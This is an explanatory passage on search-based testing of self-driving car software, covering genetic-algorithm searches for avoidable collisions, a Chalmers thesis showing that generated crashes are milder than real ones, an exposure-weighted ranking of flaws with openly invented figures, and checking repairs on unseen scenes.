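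Engineers can look for such collisions by searching first for a crash and then for weights that prevent it. This can fail completely, because the first search tends to find crashes so severe that no weights would help. Calò and colleagues got better results by searching for both at once. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and modifies the best pairs of a scene and an alternative set of weights. It favors pairs in which the scene is much more dangerous with the original weights than with the alternative ones, and the two sets of weights differ as little as possible. This method found avoidable collisions even when the two-step search found none.

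In the earlier braking example, one program counted a needless stop as 50 and hitting a pedestrian as 1,000, so it braked only when the chance of a pedestrian stepping out was above 5%. A combined search would probably find scenes in which the software estimates 4.9% and the pedestrian does step out. Reducing the 50 to 48 would prevent the collision, because the car would then brake above 4.8%. The search would lead an engineer to a number that contains a value judgement, without anyone having to invent a choice between two victims. The search couldn't show that 48 is better, because the lower threshold also causes more needless stops.

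The definition also misses some faults. If the perception software never detects a pedestrian, the planner will hit her whatever its weights are, and the search will class the crash as unavoidable, even though a different planner, or the same one with better information, might have avoided it.

### Crashes that are too mild

Generated crashes can also be too easy to avoid. In a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Olleja took near-crashes and everyday driving in which the driver behind had braked in time, and simulated them with a driver who never reacted, which turned them into rear-end crashes. The near-crashes came from 211 events in a large American study, and the everyday driving came from drone recordings of German highways. Olleja compared the generated crashes with reconstructions of real crashes from Germany.

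The real crashes had much larger differences in speed than the generated ones, and when the vehicle ahead braked, it braked harder. When Olleja added automatic emergency braking to the simulations, it prevented a larger share of the generated crashes than of the real ones, so a developer who tested only on generated crashes would overestimate the system's effectiveness.

One reason is that Olleja generated crashes only from scenes in which the vehicle ahead had braked at more than 2 m/s². In over half of the real crashes, the vehicle ahead hadn't slowed at all, and the driver behind had caught up with it. The German database also includes only crashes that injured someone, which exaggerates the difference. But a driver who never reacts is close to the worst case, so a more realistic driver would have made the generated crashes milder still.

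Simulating whole streams of traffic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Olleja points out that in a 2021 study, Feng's group checked how often its simulated crashes happened but not how severe they were. In the 2023 study, the group did compare speeds at impact, but with those in its own simulation of ordinary traffic rather than those in real crashes.

### Weighing a flaw

To decide which flaw to fix first, an engineer can estimate

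expected harm per mile = exposure × chance of a crash × severity

The following figures are invented, for 100 million miles of driving.

| Flaw | Times the scene occurs | Chance of a crash | Crashes | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late for a gentle cut-in | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Reacts late to a child between parked cars | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
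| Doesn't stop for an overturned truck in fog | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The cut-in causes the most crashes, but the child scene causes the most serious injuries. A raw count from a search could rank any of the three first, because it depends on how often the search created each scene. In the 400-metre tests by Feng and colleagues, the car crashed about once in 310 runs against learned adversaries and once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. Without the correction for exposure, its crash rate would have looked about 20,000 times too high.

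Exposure is hardest to estimate for the rarest scenes. The truck scene might be ten times more common than the table's estimate, and its flaw would then matter as much as the cut-in's. Rating severity also involves a value judgement, as it does in the planner's cost function.

The engineer should also consider where else the faulty rule could cause a crash. If the car fails to stop for the overturned truck because its software ignores stationary objects at high speed, it may also hit broken-down cars, which are far more common. Testing with an elephant on the road could likewise be useful if a car that can't classify an elephant also ignores a fallen mattress.

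### Whether a repair works on unseen cases

Fixing every crash a search finds doesn't guarantee better driving in other situations. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) warn that weights chosen to prevent one collision may not prevent others. A later version of their method therefore searches for weights that prevent several collisions at once. They also concluded that no single set of weights is best, and redesigned the planner to change its weights during driving based on what it observes. This might help, but an inspector would have more settings to check.

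Training a planner only on crashes can fail for a related reason. Liu and Feng argue that the planner also needs examples of near misses, because it has to learn which actions avoid a crash as well as which ones don't.

A fairer test of a repair uses scenes that the developer did not use to make it. By the rule of three, 300 independent new scenes without a collision would rule out, with about 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1% in scenes of that kind. New scenes from the same search may all resemble the cases already fixed, so some should come from a different search or from real crashes. The developer would also have to retest the car in ordinary driving, since a car that brakes unnecessarily might pass all 300 scenes.
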